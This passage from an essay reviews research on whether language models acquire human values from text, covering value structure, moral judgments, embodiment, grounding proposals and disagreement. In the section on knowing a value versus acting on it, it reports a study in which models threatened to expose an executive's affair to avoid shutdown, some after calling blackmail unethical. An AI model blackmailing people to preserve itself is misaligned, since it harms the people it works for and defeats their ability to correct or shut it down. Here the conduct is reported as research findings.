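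The table gives the fit with the circle, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers measured the fit for Schwartz's ten values and for the four broad groups he sorts them into.

| Model | Four groups | Four groups, random directions | Ten values | Ten values, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

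Random directions also scored above 0.5, because four points are easy to rotate into a rough match with another four, whatever they represent. All three models scored higher, but their margins of error overlap with those of the random directions, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. For the ten separate values, two of the models barely beat random directions. Han and colleagues instead cite a test in which they kept the models' directions but shuffled the names of the values, and the fit fell to about 0.17 in every model. The order of the values is therefore not arbitrary, but only the largest oppositions in Schwartz's theory appear clearly.

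Some of the fit may also come from the method. The instructions to the models defined each value in Schwartz's terms, and the model that sorted the answers had learned from human text that very likely included psychologists' accounts of the theory. All three models had been trained on human or written feedback. The result still makes it plausible that ordinary writing carries information about which values go together. Qiu (2025) makes the stronger and broader claim that human-like conceptual structure can emerge "purely from language prediction without real-world grounding". Grounding here means a link between words and what they stand for, usually through the senses and action.

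People can share a structure of values and still rank those values differently. A ruthless politician and a nurse could both find that power and benevolence conflict, yet the politician could choose power and the nurse benevolence. The circle in these models therefore accounts for much less of human agreement than the widespread preference for benevolence over power that Schwartz found in his surveys does.

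### Moral judgments compared

Language models' moral ratings of many acts closely track people's average ratings. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95. This is weaker evidence of agreement if many of the comparisons are easy, because a model that rates kidnapping a child as far worse than forgetting a birthday will get a high correlation however it rates the cases in between. Correlation also ignores differences in level, so a model could rate every act as worse than people do and still score 0.95.

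Models and people disagree more about dilemmas. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would produce a better result. In further experiments, most of the models tended to answer "no", so they reversed their advice when the researchers reworded the question.

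People rarely do that. Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training, rather than the text the models had learned from, probably introduced both tendencies. Training with feedback can therefore make a model's moral judgments less like people's as well as more like them. The strong preference for inaction is not universal among humans, since people in a Maya community in Mexico made no distinction between causing a death and letting it happen.

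The largest comparison used an online game called the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared answers from 19 models with 40 million human responses from over 200 countries and territories. Most models did not match human preferences closely. Models may do worse here because few writers have explicitly discussed choices such as whether to spare an old man or a young woman, which leaves less text to learn from. But people's answers also vary more between countries on such questions than on whether kidnapping is wrong.

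### What text leaves out

If values depend partly on the body, a text-only learner should differ most from people where bodily experience matters most. The closest test concerns words rather than moral judgments. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales. Seven of the scales don't mention the senses directly, such as how exciting a word is or whether it stands for something good or bad. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern moving a part of the body, such as the hand or mouth.

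GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained only on text, rated the same words, as did GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on both text and images. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings agreed with one person's as closely as another person's did. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no reliable evidence that the model agreed less.

| Scales | Text-only models | Models also trained on images |
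|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Movement | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-3.5's ratings of whether words stand for good or bad things had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. It evidently did not need a body to learn that people dislike what "injury" stands for. It was much worse at judging how people experience things. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the 2023 preprint of the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of 0.27 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4. The correlations for actions of the foot or leg were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

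Xu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to images, because GPT-4 gained most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the gains. For Gemini and PaLM it accounted for only 26 per cent, and only GPT-4 matched people on any of the scales for the senses and movement. Images therefore can't be the whole explanation. According to the preprint, GPT-4 also matched people on taste and on sensations inside the body, and photographs can hardly convey what hunger feels like. The developers have published little about how the models differ, so more text or more human feedback could have helped too.

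*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found that language models, when not told what to consider, associate different things with abstract words than people do. The researchers asked 21 models to list what they associated with words such as "justice", a task people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and mere associations with other words. For each kind of answer, they checked whether models and people gave it for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

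Part of that gap might reflect the difference in language, because the people responded to German words and the models to English translations. But a second experiment with different words produced much the same result, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The models did far better when the researchers asked them to rate words on a named dimension. The models rated 751 nouns on emotion, morality, colour and 11 other dimensions, and the best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, not far below the 0.89 between people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do. If the same holds for moral cases, a model could rate humiliation as highly emotional when asked, yet not mention it when explaining why a prank was wrong. It would then agree with people's verdicts but give different reasons.

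The theory that values depend on the body predicts that models will judge bodily harm less well than, for example, an insult to a flag. None of these experiments tested that prediction. Researchers could test it by comparing how closely text-only models' ratings match people's for each kind of offence.

### One model in many languages

Researchers can give one model the same dilemma in any language it handles, without the childhood associations that complicate tests of bilingual people.

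Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages and found that the models' moral verdicts often changed with the language. Their reasons changed less, and in five of the six languages they argued mostly from consequences for overall welfare. The values the models associated with a language had little consistent connection with those researchers had measured among its speakers. The models generally matched human judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese speakers.

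If a language carried its speakers' values, a model's answers should be closer to those of people in Beijing when it answers in Chinese. The pattern fits poor comprehension of other languages better, since most of these models probably learned from more English than anything else. But the multilingual trolley study found that models matched people about equally well in widely used languages and in languages with little text. Perhaps the match was too weak in every language for differences to show. The two studies also tested different models on different questions.

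A model might be right to give different verdicts in different languages. Many students in Beijing do not use *bu daode*, the usual Chinese translation of "immoral", for killing. A model that followed their usage would answer differently in Chinese and English while expressing the same values. Most experiments also do not show whether a change comes from the language of the dilemma or the language of the model's reasoning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that researchers usually change both together, or change only the language of the prompt. The two could have separate effects, because a model might read a dilemma in Chinese and reason about it in English.

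A prompt in Korean makes a model more likely to write like Korean writers, whose opinions come from their schools, churches and newspapers as well as their vocabulary. Changing the language of a prompt therefore doesn't isolate the effect of grammar.

### Whose values models resemble

Results from early models suggested that the mixture of training text affects the values in a model's output. More than 93 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in English. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, gave GPT-3 texts from several countries and found that its output sometimes replaced the values in those texts with ones more typical of the United States.

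In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI models with survey data from more than 100 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the more recent models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. The models had evidently learned something about values they didn't normally express. Text contains many conflicting values, and learning to predict it doesn't by itself give a model a reason to adopt one set over another.

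Human feedback helps determine which views a language model expresses by default. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI models trained with human feedback reflected the opinions of liberal, well-educated Americans more than earlier versions had. Whether a chatbot shares human values therefore depends partly on who its developers paid to compare answers and what instructions those people were given.

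### A record of agreement, not its cause

A language model's ability to learn human values from text does not show that humans get their agreement from language. Every text the model learned from was written by people who had felt pain and depended on adults as children, or by machines trained on such people's writing. The text could therefore record agreement that language did not produce, just as till receipts can show that people buy umbrellas in wet weeks without causing them to do so.

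The training procedure does not favour any particular values. If writers everywhere had admired men who take bread from small girls, the same procedure would have produced a model that predicted admiration. Something else must therefore explain why writers agree in condemning such men. They could have inherited this value, learned it from going hungry themselves, grown up in similar ways, faced the same problems or picked it up from what other people said. The text would look much the same in each case, so a model's success at predicting these judgments is compatible with all five causes.

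*Language writ large* raises a different possibility, that some of the coherence in models' output comes from constraints inherent in human language at scale. If that were true of values, language would supply some of the order among them as well as record them. To support this idea, researchers would have to find an order among values that appears in any large body of text, even when the writers care about very different things. The evidence from Schwartz's circle doesn't show this, because all the writers were human and may have cared about similar things.

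Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think that comparing text-only models with models that also have sensory input helps to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the two kinds of model represent a concept in the same way, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. This comparison can reasonably test what a system needs in order to use a concept, but it is a poor test of where people's concepts came from, because the writers' senses have already shaped the text. People who cannot feel pain may likewise owe their accurate ratings of described injuries to what others have told them.

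Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so ten models with the same opinion may be little better evidence than one. The same is true of a hundred societies that all learned a rule from the same missionaries.

A model's success also doesn't show how much a child could learn from talk. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A four-year-old has heard a tiny fraction of that, so the argument from the poverty of the stimulus still holds. The models do refute the strong claim that nobody could learn which acts people condemn without feeling what the victims feel.

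Researchers could learn more about causes from models by altering the training text. For example, they could remove explicit moral commentary but keep descriptions of what people did and how others reacted. If a model trained on the remaining text still ranked kindness above cruelty, that would suggest that learners can infer many norms from reactions such as tears and punishment, without hearing anyone state a rule. This result would bear on Cecilia Heyes's account of how children acquire norms, although the model would still be learning about those reactions through words.

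### Knowing a value and acting on it

A language model can predict what people value without any tendency to act on those values, just as a historian can explain why medieval knights cared about honour without caring about it himself. The model's answers to questionnaires are evidence of knowledge about human values, but researchers need to observe its behaviour before concluding that it also tends to act on them.

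Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, tested a step between the two, whether models notice that a value is at stake. They asked three chatbots whether a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa had violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. All three answered well, as they did on two other questions that mentioned dignity. They then posed four practical questions that involved dignity or well-being without mentioning it. Of the 12 answers, nine missed the problem, and two of the other three caught it only some of the time. Those chatbots are now several generations old, and four questions are very few, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But the distinction between judging a value when asked about it and noticing it unprompted is still useful, because the travellers at the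 market objected without anyone asking them about children's rights.

Models can also identify a wrong and commit it anyway, so being able to state a norm doesn't ensure that a system will follow it. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put 16 models in charge of email at an imaginary firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of trials. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the message. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

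Language models partly resemble adults with prefrontal injuries who can state rules and still break them. Those rules once motivated these adults, but an injury weakened the connection between knowing a rule and acting on it. Developers have to create that connection in a model, mostly through feedback on what it writes.

What a language model has learned about a value can influence its choices as well as its opinions. Han and colleagues tested one model on a set of text-based games that record how often a player seeks power or harms others. When they strengthened the model's internal direction for power, it did both more often, and when they strengthened the one for benevolence, it did both less often. Because the researchers intervened in the model directly, the result doesn't show how strongly benevolence guides the same model without intervention, or whether it would still do so if the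 model were given a conflicting goal.

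## Proposals for grounding values in machine learning systems

A language model can predict people's judgments well and still depart from them in cases unlike anything in its training text. People may agree about a new case because they share a response to it, such as distress at another person's pain. A system fitted to past judgments may have only a record of the judgments that distress produced. Grounding a system's values means tying them to whatever makes human values what they are, so that they hold in cases the training data did not cover. Researchers disagree about whether to tie them to a body, inherited motives, or a common language and concepts.

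### The problem of new cases

A person's behaviour reveals their values for only some outcomes, so a system could match all of those values and still be wrong about every other outcome. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never found one there, so nobody can have learned this from his behaviour.

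A system can have this problem despite a good record. Suppose people condemn an act exactly when they feel that it harms someone, and developers collect their verdicts on 1,000 written cases. In 950 of these, words like "victim" and "screamed" appear when people feel that someone is harmed and not otherwise. In the other 50 the words mislead, as when a child screams with laughter. A system that judged by these words alone would agree with people in 950 cases. Suppose it is then given 1,000 new cases, perhaps involving a technology whose victims nobody yet calls victims, and the words match the felt harm in only half of them. The system would then agree with people in only 500 cases.

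| Learner | Agrees with people in recorded cases | Agrees with people in new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the cue | 950 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Tracks the harm perfectly | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Tracks the harm but errs one time in 20 | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |

The learner that tracks the cue and the one that tracks harm imperfectly score the same on the recorded cases, but in the new cases the cue is no more accurate than a coin toss. Developers could tell the two learners apart by studying the 50 misleading cases, if they knew to look for them. If they checked 20 recorded cases at random, they would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no misleading case.

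The example is deliberately harsh. A language model can combine thousands of cues, and relying on this one would have done much less damage if it had matched the harm in 900 of the new cases. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions a real system that applied the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. But the researchers who built it had picked the pictures to produce that mistake, so it shows that such errors are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

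A learner that lacks one human mechanism may be able to make up for it with others, as people born unable to feel pain largely do when they judge injuries. But sharing a mechanism doesn't make people's judgments good. If people everywhere judge distant wrongs less harshly, they will do the same in new cases, and a machine that shared this habit would agree with them.

### Giving a machine a body

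In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz (2019) expects intelligent machines to share the foundations of human morality even if nobody designs them to. He is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is logically possible but thinks Bostrom imagines a reasoner cut off from any body or surroundings. His argument has four steps.

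1. To handle open-ended situations as people do, a machine will need a body that interacts closely with its environment, or a simulation that works in the same way.
2. It will then face limited resources, need to cooperate with others, and depend on tools, knowledge and culture that others have built.
3. Human morality grew out of these conditions. Agents who want the same thing have to take account of one another, which raises questions of fairness, reciprocity and retribution.
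4. The machine will face the same questions, so its values will probably vary no more than people's do.

Language models have since learned to do a great deal without bodies, which makes the first step harder to defend. Cruz could reply that they aren't intelligent in the full human sense, and he does argue that people wouldn't see a machine as intelligent if its goals were too far from human ones. But such a machine could still do a lot of harm.

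The third step also gives the machine a problem without determining its solution. Cruz himself lists conflict and deception, along with sharing, as ways to settle who gets a scarce resource. Shared circumstances lead to shared rules mainly among parties who need or fear one another. In the earlier fruit example, two equally strong people do better by letting whoever arrives first keep the fruit, because fights injure them. A machine that always won and never got hurt would gain 4 points each time by taking the fruit and average only 2 by respecting the rule.

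Cruz cites dogs as animals whose intelligence suits them to human society, though he grants that people bred them for it. A cuckoo chick also has a body and needs scarce food, yet it pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. Cruz also concedes that a machine need not start life helpless or have parents. Such a machine could lack the long dependence on caregivers that may be one source of human agreement on values.

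In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a more specific kind of body, in keeping with Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. Their robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors and would keep their internal condition within safe limits, as animals regulate their temperature. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, not merely by a standard its designers had set.

Such a robot would have a reason to look after itself, but it is less clear why it would look after people. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest value of *s* + *wh*, where *s* is the benefit to the robot, *h* is the benefit to a person, and *w* is the weight it gives that person. If it can either recharge its battery, which is worth 2 to it, or help someone who has fallen, which is worth 5 to them, it will help only if *w* is greater than 0.4. Having a body gives the robot a value for *s*,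 but *w* could still be zero. A robot that works to preserve itself might also resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

Man and Damasio recognised that something would have to connect the robot's feelings to those of others. They developed this idea with Leonardo Christov-Moore and other colleagues in a 2023 paper on artificial empathy. The group was concerned that machines could recognise distress without being moved by it, as a swindler can. They proposed making a machine vulnerable to harm, then having it learn to treat signs of harm to others somewhat like harm to itself. This directly addresses the machine's indifference to distress, but the machine would still need to translate human suffering into its own terms, and experience with a low battery would be little help in understanding grief.

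The human evidence gives only limited support to the idea that values are grounded in having a body. People who have never felt physical pain can still be distressed by other people's suffering, so feeling pain isn't necessary. The two patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy showed no guilt despite having ordinary bodies and sensations, so having a body isn't enough.

### Starting from inherited motives

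Another approach is to tell a machine about the motives that humans inherit and let it learn the rest. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, divide human values into three parts. Some come from reward systems that all mammals share (play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care). Others are human elaborations, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts. The rest come from deliberation and thousands of years of culture. They suggest that a system that starts with this outline could learn people's values from fewer examples and so do less harm while it learns.

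Suppose a household robot has to work out whether a shrieking toddler is distressed or playing. The toddler is in fact distressed, and each thing the robot notices is three times as likely in distress as in play (an invented figure).

| Odds of distress before observing | Observations needed to reach 27 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 9 to 1 in favour | 1 |
| Even | 3 |
| 9 to 1 against | 5 |

The robot needs two fewer observations if its prior knowledge is accurate, but two more if it is mistaken. Sarma and colleagues recognise this risk and say that doubts about whether biological and psychological findings can be reproduced are a key obstacle. They began collecting suggestions for studies to repeat. Later attempts to reproduce the hill experiment with infants and the bitter-drink experiment failed, which supports their caution.

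Their list of mammalian motives also includes rage. A machine needs to understand rage to predict what people will do, but few people would want the machine to feel it. Somebody still has to decide which human motives a machine should share and which it should only understand.

Broader appeals to biology face the same difficulty. Roger Dearnaley has proposed evolutionary psychology as a basis for learning what humans value, but humans may have evolved to favour their relatives and their own group over strangers. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants AI systems to consider what the body needs as well as what the brain wants. If a girl with anorexia asked for help to eat less, for example, the system should consider the danger to her heart. Most people would agree, but many would let a dying patient refuse treatment even while his body was still working to keep him alive. Biology can inform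 both decisions, but it doesn't establish when the body's needs should come first.

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, doubts that humans inherit most of their values directly. A child learns the concept of death, and its location in the brain is probably unpredictable. Genes therefore can't easily specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Similarly, a developer can't write a program to find the concept "tree" in a network she hasn't yet trained. Genes can more easily specify responses to signals that arrive in predictable places, such as a reaction to cute faces that starts with signals from the eye. Turner concludes that people inherit fairly simple reward circuits and ways of learning, and that their values mostly develop from these during their lives.

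He doesn't think people care about others because a circuit checks the place in the brain where the concept of a person usually forms. Such a circuit could work if the concept formed in the same place, relative to other concepts, in everyone's brain. But he argues that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so the circuit would miss the concept in them.

Commenters on Turner's essay pointed out that the body already monitors complicated needs, such as hunger, so genes could connect a learning brain to those signals as well as to sights and sounds. A simple inherited response can also train a more complicated one. A newly hatched gosling tends to follow the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. This process fails if the first moving thing is a person, much as the verbal cue fails in new cases.

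Turner relates his argument to what Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the "symbol grounding problem" for social instincts. Compassion depends on what someone believes about another person's situation, and genes can't specify how a particular brain will represent that belief. Byrnes has suggested that people involuntarily feel a trace of what they think someone else is feeling, and that inherited circuits respond to the trace. If he is right, engineers might be able to copy those circuits once researchers have identified them.

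Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. The AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. According to the theory, past rewards give people many desires, which different situations activate. Miller criticised the theory in *The heritability of human values*. A commenter there replied that describing the inherited reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, but describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. Evidence of heritability can't settle this dispute, because inherited differences in simple reward circuits could also produce differences in learned values.

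If Turner is right, developers might do better to reproduce the process that forms values than to list the values. One participant in a discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* argues that researchers should find out why people trust some other humans instead of treating that trust as a black box. Another objects that a huge gap separates what children learn early from the hard part of aligning advanced systems. Knowing how a toddler learns to comfort a friend might help make a household robot considerate, but it may be of little help in predicting how a system would behave if it had far more power than anyone around it.

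### Language and shared concepts

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment is impossible without language. He compares alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party acts for another but has different aims. For example, a car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may want to sell extra ones, and the owner can't tell which parts need replacing.

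1. Problems of this kind arise mainly because one party knows things that the other doesn't.
2. Aligning a machine's values with people's has the same structure.
3. Solving such a problem therefore requires a way to transfer information, and a more complex problem requires a richer way.
4. Language is uniquely rich, because its speakers can combine a limited number of words into an unlimited number of messages.
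5. Sufficiently complex alignment therefore requires language.

LaCroix's claim that language is necessary for value alignment is plausible for detailed wishes. A widow could point to show a robot which table to clear, but she would need sentences to explain that it should leave her husband's cup there unless visitors are coming. LaCroix does not claim that language is sufficient, so a mechanic who speaks a customer's language and uses it to lie is not a counterexample.

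The first step is weaker. LaCroix cites economists who show that a principal with complete information could write a contract that fully controls the agent, but that contract works only if someone can enforce it. An owner who knew exactly what a powerful machine was planning might still be unable to stop it.

Rane and colleagues think that people and machines need to share concepts before they can share values. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even when they have watched someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want equal shares may therefore disagree about how to divide the juice, because they share the value but not the concept of an equal amount. Shared concepts also don't guarantee shared values. A swindler needs to understand trust as well as his victims do, but he doesn't value it as they do.

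Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like concepts help a learner with new cases.

1. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each was from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to each other.
2. They obtained similarity scores for the same actions from a range of language models.
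3. A simple learning program used one model's similarity scores to estimate the value of an action from its experience of similar ones. It had 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions, and each choice earned a reward based on people's moral ratings.
4. The program then chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

The program did better, and chose fewer actions that people considered immoral, when the model's similarity scores were closer to people's. The researchers found much the same pattern when they replaced morality with other ratings, such as honesty and fairness. The main exception was ratings of how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it.

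In their mathematics, the score predicted for a new act depends on its similarity to acts already scored. Suppose that 0 is neutral, and that a program has learned scores of −40 for stealing a bicycle and −20 for stealing sweets and rates the similarity of these two acts at 0.5, where 1 means identical. It must then score emptying a stranger's bank account online. In a simple case, where the new act has the same similarity, *c*, to each of the old ones, the prediction is *c*(−40 − 20) ÷ (1 + 0.5). If *c* is 0.6, the program predicts −24. If the program relies on vocabulary and finds little in common between bicycles and bank accounts, *c* might be 0.1 and the prediction only −4.

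This is good evidence that a learner's concepts affect how it extends a value. But the 25 unfamiliar actions came from the same narrow list as the familiar ones, so they are more like the recorded cases in the verbal-cue example than the new cases. The ratings also came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers say these don't represent all perspectives.

De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring new values from more basic ones. He is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because the stranger presumably values their health. A system that only watches behaviour might see a woman get a flu vaccination and conclude that she enjoys vaccinations. If it knew that she wanted to avoid flu, it could predict how she would feel about a new medicine.

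He defines the value of an outcome *o* as *V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*). Here *r*(*o*) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome *x*. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would lower her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so the impact is 2. If she values the injection itself at −0.5, the vaccination is worth 1.5 to her. For someone already immune, the impact is 0 and the vaccination is worth −0.5.

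The method explains how people can agree about a catastrophe that has never happened, since they can work out that it would destroy things they already value. But the formula can't supply the basic values or how much each one matters, so the system still has to learn them. The formula also uses people's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should help someone smoke who wants to only because he falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless. Even if the system could predict both what he wants now and what he would want if he knew the facts, it would still need a way to choose which to act on.

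### Human feedback and written constitutions

Developers of today's chatbots mostly rely on human feedback and written principles, and neither is designed to reproduce the sources of human values. Feedback lets people reward answers they like without having to explain why. But they can compare only the answers they see, and may reward one that sounds kind over one that does more good. Wynn and colleagues describe feedback as promising but significantly limited. In the verbal-cue example, feedback on the recorded cases would reward the learner that tracks the cue 95 per cent of the time.

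Written principles can cover cases that nobody has listed. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a comparable document called the Model Spec. A principle stated with its reason should be easier to extend to new cases than a verdict given without one. But a model told to avoid harm still has to recognise harm that isn't described in the usual words.

Bridgers suggests that carefully selected people could answer and discuss a series of questions, and that an AI system could then turn their answers into a draft constitution. The system would also describe how it would act on the draft in different scenarios. Reviewers might notice a value the system had missed or an exception they had forgotten to mention. They could then catch a misleading cue before the system acted on it, but only in the scenarios somebody had thought to include.

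Good behaviour in AI systems may also not have to depend on grounding alone. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that the social norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI systems. A man who cares nothing for a hungry child may still not steal her bread because he fears the police or his neighbours. If much of human decency depends on such pressures, copying human values into a machine would reproduce only part of what makes people behave well. Developers and governments would have to supply the rest through monitoring and enforcement.

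### The argument that human values are contingent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that advanced AI built with current methods is likely to kill everyone, and they doubt that these methods would produce human values. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that human kindness depended on particular features of evolution and history.

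Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans needed to predict their neighbours, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Imagining another person's pain was never completely separate from feeling pain, so people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. A machine doesn't start with a human body or a brain like a human's, so it has to learn to predict people in some other way, and it can do so without sharing their pain. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which works well without blood.

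They add that culture could also have developed differently. They think the belief that all people are equal before God helped end slavery, and that humanity might not have come to value concern for everyone without some such belief. This history also makes them doubt that developers could raise an AI like a child, because a different kind of mind would respond differently to the same lessons.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strong against the view that intelligence produces kindness by itself, but less convincing as a reason to think kindness would be hard to copy. The shapes of the letters in the alphabet are accidents of history, but a machine can reproduce them perfectly because it has examples. A language model likewise learns from an enormous record of what people have said and done out of kindness, which an alien species would not have. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that predicting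 kind words doesn't require caring about anyone. This reply has some force, because models have produced text calling blackmail unethical and then committed it.

Their account of empathy also seems incomplete, because people who have never felt physical pain can still respond to someone else's. The claim about slavery is harder to assess because history happened only once. Many Christians defended slavery for centuries, and enslaved people didn't need a universalist religion to object to their enslavement.

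### Whose values to use

Developers who perfectly reproduced the sources of human values would also reproduce human disagreements. Cruz accepts this and expects machines to vary in their values about as much as people do. He also worries that engineers will make machines too much like members of the engineers' own culture. Yudkowsky and Soares see the variety of human values as a bad sign, because engineers want a process that gives the same result every time.

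Some disagreements would disappear if people knew more. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of leaded petrol. Legislators with different political outlooks could agree to act once it was clear that lead was damaging children's brains, because none of them wanted that. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even perfect knowledge would make everyone agree, and people who accept the same facts can still rank their values differently.

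Voting doesn't always settle the ranking. Suppose three relatives have to tell a care robot what matters most when it talks to their dying father. One ranks honesty first, then comfort, then obedience to the doctor. Another ranks comfort first, then obedience, then honesty, and the third ranks obedience first, then honesty, then comfort. Two of the three put honesty above comfort, two put comfort above obedience, and two put obedience above honesty, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. The family could break the deadlock by giving one person the final say or by drawing lots, but their shared human nature doesn't determine which method they should use.

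Rane and colleagues observe that societies handle conflicts over values imperfectly, through elections and courts, and they want any process for AI to be democratic and open to everyone. This demand is reasonable, but it already puts equality above values such as deference to religious authority, and some people would reject it for that reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers don't need to resolve these questions before dealing with the worst danger, because a large majority of people would choose for humanity to survive. That is enough agreement to rule out some systems, but not to decide what a chatbot should say to a woman who asks whether she should have an abortion. People would disagree about whether it should give her an opinion at all.
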